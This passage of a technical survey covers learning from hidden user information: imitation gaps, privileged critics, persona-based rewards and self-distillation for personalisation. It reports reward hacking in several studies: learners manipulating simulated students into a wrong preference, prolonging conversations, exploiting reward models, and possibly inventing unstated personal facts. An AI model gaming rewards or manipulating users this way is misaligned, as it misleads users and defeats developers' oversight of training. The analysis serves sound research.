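In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) work out when a learner can eventually match a better-informed expert. They compare off-policy learning, which uses recorded expert behaviour, with on-policy learning, which uses the learner's own attempts. On-policy learning needs either an expert who can comment on those attempts or an environment in which the developer can compare them with the expert's behaviour.

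Swamy and colleagues first extended the slot-machine problem to 2,000 rounds and varied how often the expert chose wrongly and how often the feedback was false. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed completely in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it repeated its first choice indefinitely, which they call latching, and was right one time in five. The off-policy learner did better when the expert was less reliable, which fits the calculation above. If experts often choose wrongly, a choice is weaker evidence, and the feedback can outweigh it. Both learners computed their formulas for updating beliefs exactly, so the off-policy learner failed because its formula was wrong, not because it was imperfectly trained.

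Trained networks behaved similarly in two simulated running tasks. In one, a two-legged robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew, while the learner saw whether it was running too fast or too slow. Seeing the last five time steps made the off-policy learner worse, because it could now copy its own previous actions, even though this history should have helped it work out the target. The on-policy learner showed no such sharp decline. These results are averages over only four training runs.

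The theory concerns the average reward per step over a very long episode, so mistakes at the beginning don't count if the learner recovers from them. It rests on two main conditions:

- **Identifiability:** the history of observations and actions must eventually reveal whatever the expert's decisions depend on.
- **Recoverability:** the expert must be able to repair any single mistake at a limited cost, $H$.

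The learner must also be able to represent a policy that matches the expert once the history is long enough. Under these conditions, the gap in average reward between expert and learner satisfies

$$\text{gap}_{\text{on}} \le \epsilon_{\text{on}} H, \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{off}} \le \sum_{t} \big(\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta_{\text{off}}(t)\big).$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$ is the mismatch with the expert that remains late in the learner's own attempts. It goes to zero if the learner eventually finds out what it needs. The off-policy bound adds up the mismatches $\epsilon_{\text{off}}$ at all time steps, so early errors stay in the sum, together with $\delta_{\text{off}}$, the error that arises because the history has not yet revealed the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the off-policy gap is about as large as this bound, even though the learner's error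 on the recorded data vanishes over time.

The recipe case does not meet the identifiability condition. As stated, the condition requires the history to reveal the hidden fact under every policy the learner might follow, including policies that never ask. If the learner gives a recipe without asking and the conversation ends, the history does not reveal the user's diet.

Suppose instead that the same user comes back for 100 recipes and complains if one is wrong. An on-policy learner would guess once and then get the other 99 right, losing 0.5 on average. A learner that asks at the start would lose 0.1. Averaged over 100 recipes, these losses are 0.005 and 0.001 per recipe. Both are close to zero, so both learners would be successful by the theory's standard. The first guess matters much more for an assistant that has only two or three turns before it gives advice.

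### Telling the learner what a question costs

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, use a classic two-door puzzle to study a case where the learner has to explore but the expert never does. Opening one door gives a reward of 10 for finding gold, and opening the other gives −100 for finding a tiger. The agent can listen for the tiger first, which reduces its reward by 1. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. An agent that copies the expert doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random and averages −45, while an agent that listens first earns 9 (assuming perfect hearing and ignoring the small discount for later rewards). The copy fails for the same reason as in the recipe case, but the penalty for a wrong guess is much larger.

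ADVISOR could solve this puzzle because it has access to the true reward in training. Vuorio and colleagues assume that the developer has only the expert's demonstrations and a simulator. Their method has three steps:

1. It infers from the demonstrations what the expert is trying to achieve. The result is a probability distribution over possible rewards.
2. The developer adds a prior belief about how costly it is to explore in ways the expert never did, such as listening at the doors.
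3. The method computes the policy with the highest expected reward, given these beliefs and the learner's uncertainty about the hidden fact.

The second step is essential because the expert never listens, so its demonstrations are equally compatible with a small penalty for listening and a huge one. In the experiments, agents without this prior didn't learn to listen first. With it, the amount of listening depended on the number the developer chose. When listening seemed almost as good as finding the gold, the agent listened for a long time before opening a door. When it seemed exactly as good, the agent never opened one. When it seemed to carry a large penalty, the agent went back to guessing.

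In the recipe case, the developer would have to supply the 0.1 penalty for asking a question. Asking is worth $1 - c$, where $c$ is the penalty, and guessing is worth 0.5, so a rough estimate leads to the right behaviour as long as it is below 0.5. With a penalty of zero, though, nothing would discourage the model from asking more questions after the user had answered.

The first step also has to account for the hidden fact. In another experiment, the expert preferred a pleasant route but usually found it closed, so it took an unpleasant one. A method that ignored the closure could infer that the expert liked the unpleasant route, and an agent trained on that inference did worse. Similarly, if most users are vegetarian, a method that ignores personas might infer from an oracle's behaviour that vegetarian recipes are better in general.

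These experiments are small, and Vuorio and colleagues gave the method a lot of help: the correct way to infer the hidden fact from an agent's history, and a list of the situations in which exploring was safe. For an assistant, that list is easy to write because it consists of asking questions. Inferring from gold responses what makes advice good for a particular user is much harder, and they did not attempt anything like it.

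### When copying works

Copying a better-informed teacher has worked well in robotics. In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a driving agent that could see an exact map of its surroundings, with every lane, vehicle, pedestrian and traffic light. They then used it to teach a second agent, which received only a forward-facing camera image, its own speed and a command such as "turn left". The second agent completed every test route of a standard driving simulation in an unfamiliar town and weather, which no earlier system had done.

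The teacher's extra knowledge wasn't enough by itself. On one of the harder sets of routes, the success rates were:

| Training of the camera agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Copying the original expert directly | 20% |
| Copying the map-reading teacher | 16% |
| The same, on the learner's own driving | 64% |
| Copying what the teacher would do for every possible command | 96% |
| Both additions | 100% |

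Training the learner on its own driving raised the result by 48 points, as the work on self-delusion would suggest. Supervision for every command raised it even more without any driving by the learner, so on-policy training isn't the only way to improve a copy. At every moment, this supervision showed the learner what the teacher would do if told to turn left, turn right, go straight or follow the lane, instead of only what the teacher actually did.

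*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used a similar approach for a four-legged robot. In simulation, the walking policy had access to 17 physical quantities, such as friction, payload and motor strength, compressed into eight numbers. A real robot can't measure these quantities directly, so a second network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's last half-second of movement. This works because slippery ground or a heavy load makes a leg move differently from how the controller commanded. The second network trained on histories in which the robot walked using that network's own imperfect estimates.

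In simulated tests, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with estimates and 76.2% with the true values. Without the estimator, the same walking policy succeeded 52.1% of the time. A policy trained without the extra information reached 62.4%, so training a policy to rely on information that later disappears can make it perform worse than if it had never received that information.

These results suggest that privileged information helps if the learner can recover it in use, but the recipe case shows that this rule is incomplete. The learner can recover most of the map from the camera image, and the friction of the ground from the robot's own movements. Copying still fails in the recipe case, even though the learner could find out the user's diet by asking one question.

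Copying a better-informed teacher can work when the learner picks up the missing information while imitating the teacher. For example, a robot that walks like its teacher collects evidence about the ground as it walks. But an assistant that answers like its oracle collects no evidence about the user, because the behavior it copies doesn't include asking the questions that would provide that evidence.

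| Problem | Hidden from the learner | How the learner could find out | Does copying produce that behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Map of the surroundings | Looking at the camera image | Yes |
| Walking | Friction, load, motor strength | Walking | Yes |
| Slot machines | The best machine | Playing and watching the results | Yes, but the learner may misread the results |
| Corridor | Which end has the goal | Walking to one end | Only by chance |
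| Doors with a tiger | Which door is safe | Listening | No |
| Recipe | The user's diet | Asking | No |

The driving and walking experiments also show that the learner only needs to recover the part of the teacher's knowledge that affects its next action. When the robot's network had to estimate the 17 quantities instead of the eight-number summary, success fell to 56.5%. When Chen and colleagues had one network reconstruct the map from the camera image and another drive by the reconstruction, the system never succeeded on more than 65% of routes. Similarly, an assistant recommending dinner needs to know whether the user eats meat, but not the rest of the persona.

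A learner can also fail to recover information that is recoverable in principle. In a newer version of the driving simulation, teacher and learner both completed every route on empty roads in familiar weather. In unfamiliar weather, the teacher still completed every route, but the learner completed only 70%. The lanes were still in the image, but the learner had not learned to find them in that weather. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) addresses a related weakness in a two-legged robot, whose estimates of the hidden quantities were imperfect. It adds a final round of reinforcement learning in which the walking policy receives these estimates instead of the true values, so it can adapt to their errors. An assistant trained only on users who state their diet plainly could similarly miss the hint when a user mentions in passing that she hasn't cooked bacon in years.

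In another respect the rule is too strict, because a teacher can help even when its private information never becomes available to the learner. In the game with four doors, the learner could not find out which of the three open doors gave the 2. Yet ADVISOR reached a score that reinforcement learning alone did not, presumably because the learner copied the ten-digit code from the teacher. The code was the same in every game, so the learner could memorize it. An assistant can similarly learn anything in the oracle's answers that holds for all users, such as how to cook lentils.

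## Is it safer to give the hidden information to a judge or critic that only hands out rewards?

Giving the persona to a judge is safer than training the learner on the oracle's text, because the judge only scores the learner's own words and gives it no private details to copy. But a reward based on the persona can still encourage guessing, and in several experiments learners raised their scores in ways that didn't help the user.

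### Averaging rewards instead of actions

Let $s$ be the full situation, including the persona, and $h$ the part the learner sees, which is the request and the conversation so far. A judge that knows the persona gives the reward $R(s,a)$ for the learner's next text $a$. The learner can't distinguish between the personas that fit $h$. From its side, as Baisero and Amato (2021) write in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, the reward is therefore

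$$R(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) \mid h\big] = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, R(s,a).$$

A learner that copies a teacher also learns an average, but of the teacher's actions, and a well-informed teacher never asks questions. A learner that maximises reward compares the average rewards of its own options, which include asking. In the recipe case, if half the users are vegetarian and asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1, either recipe averages 0.5 and asking first averages 0.9. The persona affects every reward, but the best policy depends only on $h$.

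The average covers only the users in training, and there may be few of them. If a developer trained with rewards on STaR-GATE's 50 personas, whose first names the learner sees, the rewards alone could leak private facts to the learner. It could discover by trial and error that advice for an astrophysicist scores well whenever the user is called Zara, and then treat every later Zara as an astrophysicist.

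### When guessing earns more than asking

Suppose 70% of users are vegetarian and a question costs 0.4. Serving everyone the vegetarian recipe earns 0.7 on average, while asking first earns 0.6. The learner that maximises reward therefore never asks, and 30% of users always get the wrong recipe. In general, if the majority's share is $p$ and a question costs $c$, asking is worthwhile only if

$$1 - c > p.$$

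Guessing is the better choice under the reward values the developer set, so the learner hasn't made a mistake. A developer who finds the result unacceptable can lower the penalty for a question below 0.3, or subtract more than a third of a point for a wrong recipe.

A learner can also get stuck on the majority's recipe when asking would be better. If 70% of users are vegetarian and asking carries a penalty of 0.1, a learner that asks and uses the reply earns 0.9. One that asks but always serves the vegetarian recipe earns 0.6 on average, less than the 0.7 it would earn without asking. Asking lowers the learner's average reward unless it uses the reply at least a third of the time, so it may stop asking before it learns to use the replies. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem. In ordinary training, the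 reward for personalisation comes only at the end of a conversation, and some groups of users are much larger than others, so the learner settles on what suits the majority.

### A reward for the right recommendation

Wan and colleagues built a task in which the final reward depends directly on a hidden profile. The learner plays a health adviser who talks to a simulated user and then recommends one of eight forms of exercise. Each user has 20 attributes, and a fixed rule determines the correct recommendation from a few of them, such as age, injuries and a preference for the outdoors. For example, the correct recommendation for an uninjured, outdoorsy extrovert under 55 is a team sport. The learner earns the final reward only if its recommendation matches the rule's.

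On the project's website, Wan and colleagues report that this reward raised the success rate from 54% to 68.5%. If all the attribute values in the paper's list are equally likely, a learner that asked nothing could be right about 30% of the time by guessing the most common answer, so this one did more than that. But if users replied clearly, a learner could reach about 77%, more than this one did with the reward alone, by asking one question about age and injuries and one about indoor or outdoor activities, then guessing the rest.

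The learner also did worse with new users than with those in training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details and recommendations. The profiles contain many such details, including names, pets and places visited. This would be a milder form of the problem with Zara's name, but the website doesn't include a direct test of it.

### A reward for finding out who the user is

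The remedy, called CURIO, adds a reward at every turn for learning about the user. After each reply, a classifier uses the conversation so far to assign a probability $p_t(u)$ to each possible user type $u$. The developer knows the true type $u^*$ and can reward the learner when the probability of that type rises. With this addition, the success rate on the exercise task was as high as 87.5%.

The gain in log-probability, $\log p_{t+1}(u^*) - \log p_t(u^*)$, is similar to STaR-GATE's score but uses the user's type instead of the gold response. A type is a single label, so GPT-4's phrasing can't affect the result. But the developer needs a list of types, which doesn't exist for a free-form persona like Zara's.

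A second experiment tested several versions of the reward. The learner taught school subjects to simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. A reward model scored each lesson without regard to the student's preference, and training added the turn-by-turn reward to this score with a weight of 9. The baseline learner received only the lesson score. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared pairs of lessons, once for how well they suited the student and once for general quality. In the table, $K$ is the number of types, and the percentages are win rates against the baseline.

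| Reward for one turn | Formula | Suits the student | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $p_{t+1}(u^*) - 1/K$ | 63% | 40.5% |
| Gain in accuracy | $p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$ | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Gain in log accuracy | $\log p_{t+1}(u^*) - \log p_t(u^*)$ | 74% | 57.5% |
| Information gain | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{t+1} \Vert p_t)$ | 74% | 33% |
| Certainty | $\sum_u p_{t+1}(u) \log p_{t+1}(u) + \log K$ | 48.25% | 64.75% |

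Each percentage appears to come from 400 comparisons, which would give a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gain in log accuracy was the only reward that improved both measures. Most of that improvement came from students who liked stories: it won 94.5% of comparisons for them and 53.5% for the others.

Wan and colleagues justify the "gain" rewards with a theorem on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. If $b_t$ is the belief about the user at turn $t$ and $\phi$ is any function of it, adding

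$$\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

to each turn's reward does not change the best policy. Here $\gamma$ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. The theorem's setting is a process without an end, in which discounting shrinks the final term to nothing. Real conversations stop. Over $T$ turns without discounting, the additions sum to $\phi(b_T) - \phi(b_0)$, so the learner earns more if the classifier is surer of the true type at the end, and the best policy can change after all.

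That would be an advantage in the case where 70% of users are vegetarians and asking a question lowers the reward by 0.4. A classifier given only these shares assigns the true type an average probability of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Asking raises it to 1, a gain of 0.42. If the developer adds this gain to the reward with a weight above 0.24, asking earns more than guessing.

A developer can also reward questions without any hidden profile. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) did this in *ClarifyDelphi*, a system that asks for missing context before it judges whether an action is acceptable. For each question, one model generates an answer that would support the initial judgment and another that would weaken it. Another model judges the situation with each answer added, and the reward is how much its two verdicts differ, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. If someone has offered a cup of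 coffee, asking who received it scores well because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler, while asking when it happened scores badly. Across 500 situations, human evaluators rated the system's questions more relevant and informative than those from the alternatives. This reward contains no private facts that could leak, and a question can't score well just because it suited one user, but the reward's usefulness depends on how realistic the generated answers are.

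### A critic that has read the solution

Many reinforcement-learning methods use a critic, a model that estimates how good each of the learner's moves was. Developers need the critic only during training, so it can have information that the learner lacks. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested such a critic in *SWEET-RL* on a programming task. The learner receives a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to question a simulated colleague who has the reference code. It succeeds if its function passes all ten hidden tests.

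The critic reads the conversation $o_t$ and the reference code $c$. It scores the learner's message $a_t$, which consists of $L$ tokens, by

$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{1:l-1}, c)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the critic and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before its training. Training has two stages:

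1. The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task. Its loss, $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \sum_t A_\theta^+ - \beta \sum_t A_\theta^-\big)$, falls when the total score of the more successful conversation rises above that of the other.
2. At each turn, the learner writes 16 candidate messages from the conversation alone, and the critic ranks them. Direct preference optimization then trains the learner to prefer a random message from the top half to one from the bottom half.

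The first stage needs only the outcome of each whole conversation, but the second can give credit to a single useful question. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on 1,000 tasks:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preference training on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
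| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the reference code, using the critic was worse than using no critic, so its advantage seems to depend on the hidden information. Fine-tuning on successful conversations often just taught the model to memorise the solution to each training task. SWEET-RL's learner and GPT-4o both scored 40.4%, though both models are old by 2026 standards.

The second stage uses only the order of the candidates, not the size of their scores, which creates a weakness that the argument from expected reward does not cover. In the recipe case, 70% of users are vegetarian and asking a question lowers the score by 0.1. For a vegetarian, an accurate critic that knows the persona ranks the vegetarian recipe, which scores 1, above the question, which scores 0.9. For anyone else, the recipe scores 0 and the question still scores 0.9, so the critic ranks the question higher. The question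 has the better average score, 0.9 against 0.7, but it loses 70% of the comparisons, so training on them would favour the recipe.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test for this effect. Their programming task probably produces it less than dinner recipes would, because guessing the missing details rarely works. The untrained model succeeded only 6.9% of the time when it had to write its function without asking anything.

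### Why the critic also needs the conversation

Baisero and Amato prove that a critic with hidden information need not distort training, provided it also reads what the learner has seen. They study policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of each action in proportion to its estimated value. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the total reward the learner can expect after taking action $a$ with history $h$, and $Q(h,s,a)$ the same quantity for a known hidden state $s$. Averaged over the states that fit the history, the second equals the first:

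$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[Q(h,s,a)\big] = Q(h,a)$$

The learner's probabilities $\pi(a \mid h)$ don't depend on $s$, so the developer can use the better-informed critic without changing the average update:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(h_t, s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward. One user's persona may push an update in the wrong direction, but these errors cancel out across all the users who could have had the same conversation.

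A critic that knows only the hidden state has no such guarantee. Suppose half the users are vegetarian, asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, and the learner almost never asks, so its average reward is about 0.5. A critic that knows only that the user is vegetarian estimates the value at 0.5 both before and after a question, because the user's diet hasn't changed. A common formula for a move's credit is its immediate reward plus the value afterwards minus the value before. The question's credit is then $-0.1 + 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.1$, while the credit for guessing is 0 on average, so training discourages the question. If the critic also reads the conversation and the learner uses the reply, the value after the question is 1 and the question's credit is 0.4.

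Baisero and Amato's general proof uses the same weakness. Two histories can fit the same hidden states equally well and still lead the learner to act differently, so their true values differ. But a critic that sees only the state must give them the same average value. Such a critic often has no well-defined target, because a state's value depends on how the learner reached it, which the state doesn't record.

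The comparison covered eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs per setting. In one task, called Heaven-Hell, the agent must visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven. The agent learned either version of this task only when the critic saw both the history and the hidden state. The critic that saw only the hidden state was competitive in one of the eight tasks. In three tasks, the full critic performed about the same as an ordinary critic that reads only the history.

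Baisero and Amato conjecture that the hidden state makes the critic easier to train because it summarises the history. By their argument, any other state drawn at random from those that fit the history could replace it. An assistant's critic could then use a random persona compatible with the conversation instead of the user's own. The paper's experiments do not test this substitution. SWEET-RL's critic receives both the conversation and the reference code, as the theorem requires, but the learner then trains on rankings, so the proof does not apply to the method as a whole.

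### How learners exploit these rewards

Wan and colleagues observed learners steering the simulated user. When the reward was the classifier's certainty, whether or not it was right, the learner pushed students towards hands-on activities. In a published example, a student says that she loves stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning too and proposes experiments, and the student soon agrees that she learns best by doing things. Her agreement gives the classifier evidence for the wrong type. Against the baseline, this learner won 96% of comparisons for students who liked activities and 0.5% for those who liked stories, a gap that the average of 48.25% doesn't show.

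A reward for the true type removes the incentive to steer, because talking a student out of her real preference lowers $p(u^*)$. But steering is not inevitable without such a reward. The information-gain reward also ignores the true type, yet the model trained on it beat the baseline for both groups, with 66.5% and 81.5%. The baseline had found another exploit, teaching through "role-playing video", which no student preferred but the reward model scored highly.

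Learners also prolonged conversations in training when the reward was plain accuracy, but not when it was the gain in log accuracy. The plain accuracy reward is given at every turn, so with two student types, a learner that has identified the student collects up to 0.5 for each further turn. A reward for the gain in accuracy totals at most about 0.5 over the whole conversation if the classifier starts out undecided. One published lesson from the accuracy-trained learner consists almost entirely of ideas for stories about bookworms and never reaches a recognisable school subject, so it suits the student's taste but teaches her very little. In SWEET-RL, the learner's messages instead became shorter and shorter when Zhou and colleagues stopped dividing the critic's score by message length, and success fell to 3.6%.

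The evidence that learners draw out everything with one broad question is weaker. Deng and colleagues noticed that this was possible when their simulated user revealed its goal in reply to vague questions, so they made the user stricter. CURIO's learner began to ask about the student's preference in the first turn, but that is the right question when there are only two types. The strategy would be much more effective with a simulated user that recites its persona when asked "Tell me about yourself". STaR-GATE limits each reply to three sentences, which offers some protection.

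The incentives suggest that a model might learn to decorate its answers with personal details, but so far neither Wan and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues have measured this. In the closest observation, Zhou and colleagues gave an untrained Llama model the reference code and had it choose between the learner's possible messages. They found that a message's length and format easily distracted the model from whether the message helped with the task. A judge that has the persona might similarly reward an answer for sounding personal.

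Suppose such a judge adds $b$ points for a correct remark about the user and subtracts $d$ points for a false one, without checking whether the user ever mentioned it. If 70% of users are vegetarian, opening with "since you're vegetarian" pays off on average when

$$0.7\,b > 0.3\,d,$$

that is, unless a false remark costs more than 2.3 times what a correct one earns. Inventions that the persona doesn't contradict may cost nothing at all. A description of fewer than ten sentences leaves out most of a person's life, so a judge might not object to a python that the persona never mentions.

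## What happens when a better-informed copy of the model grades every token?

A judge gives one score for a whole answer, so the learner has to find out by trial and error which words earned it. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model that sees hidden information grades every token. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for mathematics, where the hidden information is a worked solution. Several later systems use a user's hidden preferences instead. Grading every token makes training fast, but it also pulls the learner towards text that makes sense only given the hidden information.

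### How the grading works

The learner writes an answer $\hat y$ to a problem $x$. The teacher, which also has the hidden context $c$ in its prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at each position in the answer, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards them. Zhao and colleagues freeze the teacher at the learner's initial weights and instruct it to solve the problem in its own way, although it never writes anything.

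With $p_S$ for the learner and $p_T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, c, \hat y_{<n}) \,\big\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the divergence, because connecting words otherwise outweighed the mathematical ones. Above the cap, an entry's contribution doesn't change with the probability the learner gives it, so training no longer pushes that probability up.

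The grade for a single token $v$ is the difference between two log-probabilities. If $h$ stands for the problem and the text so far, it is

$$a(v) = \log p_T(v \mid h, c) - \log p_S(v \mid h).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer to Zara has reached the words "Before the interview, go". With her persona in the prompt, the teacher gives "sailing" a probability of 0.3, while the learner gives it 0.0005, so the grade is 6.4. The persona lowers the probability of "somewhere" from 0.2 to 0.05, so its grade is −1.4. Robert and Qader derive that, without the cap, training raises the learner's score for every token with a positive grade and lowers it for the others.

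Before training, teacher and learner have the same weights, so both probabilities come from one model $p$. The grade is then the pointwise mutual information between the token and the hidden context, an account that Robert and Qader credit to Shen and colleagues (2026). Bayes' rule gives it a second form:

$$a(v) = \log \frac{p(v \mid h, c)}{p(v \mid h)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid h, v)}{p(c \mid h)}$$

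The right-hand side measures how much the token would help a reader guess the hidden context. When this is summed over an answer, all the terms cancel except the first and last, as in *CIGPO*'s rewards, leaving $\log p(c \mid x, \hat y) - \log p(c \mid x)$. The answer that makes the persona easiest to guess therefore earns the highest total. STaR-GATE's score also rises when a text makes hidden information easier to predict, but there the clues come from the user's replies. In self-distillation, the learner can add clues itself, for example by writing that sailing will calm Zara when she has never mentioned sailing.

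The formula is exact only for a model whose probabilities obey Bayes' rule, and a language model's probabilities obey it only roughly. As the learner trains, the grade also gains a second term, which is the token's log-probability under the untrained model minus its log-probability under the learner. This term pulls the learner back towards its starting point.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

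A correct guess gets a high grade, but most guesses are wrong. Suppose ten hobbies are equally likely. At a point where the answer could mention a hobby, the teacher gives the user's real hobby a probability of 0.8, each of the other nine 0.001, and a neutral phrase such as "something you enjoy" the remaining 0.191. A learner that averages over users gives each hobby 0.081 and the neutral phrase 0.191. Naming a hobby then gets a grade of 2.3 if right and −4.4 if wrong, or −3.7 on average, while the neutral phrase gets 0.

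Whether training discourages the guess depends on the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. For a given point in the text, the best learner under each version is

$$\text{forward: } p_S(v) = \sum_c P(c)\, p_T(v \mid c), \qquad \text{reverse: } p_S(v) \propto \exp \sum_c P(c) \log p_T(v \mid c).$$

The forward version gives the ordinary average, so the learner names a hobby 81% of the time and is nearly always wrong. The reverse version gives a geometric average, in which one very low probability makes the whole product small, so the learner names a hobby only 9% of the time. This protection works only if the teacher gives some probability to a neutral phrase, because otherwise the learner has no neutral alternative to naming a hobby.

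In this example, forward training wouldn't change the learner, because the learner already averages correctly over users. It can still help a real model whose average is poor, for example one that underestimates how many job applicants want help with nerves.

Because the learner trains on its own text, the teacher can correct a wrong guess in the tokens that follow it. Ortega and colleagues proposed this remedy for self-delusion. But the teacher already has the user's preferences, so it still has no reason to ask a question.

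### Criteria that the user never stated

*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to hidden preferences. Its system, GRASP, uses LaMP-QA, a benchmark built from questions that people have posted. Each question comes with the user's earlier posts and a list of criteria for a good answer, which the benchmark's creators extracted from the user's explanation of the question. The learner sees the question and ten relevant earlier posts. The teacher also sees the explanation and the criteria, and each criterion comes with a reason and a quotation from the user.

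A teacher that knows the criteria may not use them, so Qiu and colleagues first had it answer every training question and kept only the questions where its answer fully met all the criteria. This removed 19% of the questions for Qwen3 4B and 63% for Gemma 2 9B. In the test, another model rates how well an answer covers each criterion, and the final score runs from 0 to 1.

| Learner | Untrained, with earlier posts | Fine-tuned on the best of five answers | Separate planner | Reinforcement learning | GRASP |
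|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.405 | 0.420 | 0.461 | 0.398 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.428 | 0.444 | 0.464 | 0.484 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.450 | 0.459 | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.518 | 0.523 | 0.614 | 0.500 | 0.618 |

Fine-tuning on the best of five answers is the method in this comparison most similar to log-probability filtering, although it uses a judge and selects answers instead of conversations. It added at most 0.016 to the untrained score, while GRASP added between 0.100 and 0.120. Selection can only pick from answers the learner already writes, whereas the teacher can raise the probability of words the learner would rarely have used.

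The advantage over reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because, with two of the four models, the reinforcement-learning baseline scored below the untrained model. Qiu and colleagues may not have found good settings for it. The planner, a separate model that predicts the criteria from the question and earlier posts, came within 0.005 of GRASP on Qwen3 4B. A developer can read the planner's predictions before the learner uses them, but can't read criteria that have been absorbed into the weights.

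The gain depends on the content of the criteria. When Qiu and colleagues paired each question with another question's criteria, the trained models scored between 0.405 and 0.516, no better than the untrained ones. A teacher that saw only one randomly chosen criterion still produced between 64% and 75% of the full gain. A larger teacher model brought no clear benefit. Similarly, STaR-GATE worked about as well with a small oracle as with GPT-4.

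However, the shuffled lists were about other topics as well as other people. A question about diet might have come with criteria for an answer about films. The control therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the particular user and how much from learning what most people who ask such a question want to know. Using criteria from a different user who asked nearly the same question would separate the two.

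Qiu and colleagues do not test for unsupported details. The score measures only coverage, so it does not penalize an answer for stating a private fact that appears in neither the question nor the earlier posts. The teacher's prompt may add to the risk, because it forbids the teacher to mention or allude to its private notes, so that no reader can tell it had them. This presumably keeps phrases such as "according to the notes" out of the answers, but it also encourages the teacher to state private facts without giving a source.

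In one of the paper's examples, training raised the learner's probability of "cat" after the words "Given your" from 0.00004 to 0.87, compared with 0.99 for the teacher. The example doesn't include the user's earlier posts, so it could show either a success, where the learner has learned to use posts that mention a cat, or a leak, where it has learned to invent a pet. Over 90 test answers, training reduced the average divergence between teacher and learner from 1.10 to 0.44. Part of the remaining gap may be the conditional mutual information, which training cannot remove.

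In another example, a user asks whether eating bone marrow is forbidden. The hidden criteria include references to the Tanakh, the Hebrew Bible. Both the untrained and the trained model answer in terms of Jewish dietary law. The untrained model then points out that the user hasn't named a religious tradition and invites clarification, which the paper presents as a fault. The trained model cites Leviticus and doesn't ask which tradition the user means. It also contradicts itself, saying that marrow is generally permissible and that the ban on blood includes marrow. The judge still gave it full marks for coverage.

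### One estimate for teacher and learner

A developer can narrow the teacher's advantage by showing both models the same description of the user. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, built a system called HypReflect on this idea. It works in three stages:

1. The model divides the user's past conversations into chunks and writes hypotheses about the user's preferences from each one, with a confidence from 1 to 5.
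2. It compares hypotheses across recent chunks, merges those that agree and revises those that later evidence contradicts.
3. Teacher and learner both read the resulting estimate. The teacher also reads the user's next message, and training minimises the reverse KL divergence.

The learner now has the estimate too, which it can use without guessing, but only the teacher has the user's next message. If Zara writes "shorter, please" after an answer, the teacher favours a shorter answer even before she has complained. The learner can use that lesson later, because the preference will soon be part of its estimate. But if she next writes that the interview will be by video, the teacher favours advice about video before anyone has mentioned it.

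Hwang and colleagues compared the system with plain self-distillation on the raw history. Averaged over three models, the results were:

| Task | Measure | Plain self-distillation | With the shared estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to feedback on writing style | Win rate against the untrained model | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Using facts from past conversations | Win rate against the untrained model | 63.4% | 66.6% |
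| Predicting a user's choice of flight | Accuracy | 70.0% | 70.8% |

Most of the improvement came from self-distillation itself, and the shared estimate helped a little. On the flight task, the untrained models averaged 41.0%, and giving them refined hypotheses raised this to only 45.6%. The gains also held for users who weren't in the training data. For new users in the second task, plain self-distillation won 57.0% to 71.7% of comparisons, and the version with the shared estimate won 62.9% to 71.6%.

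None of these scores counts unsupported details. A hypothesis about the user can itself be unsupported, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a wrong one could reinforce assumptions about that user. But because the hypothesis is written down, a developer can check claims in the answer against it, and check the hypothesis against the conversations.

### Learning from what the user did next

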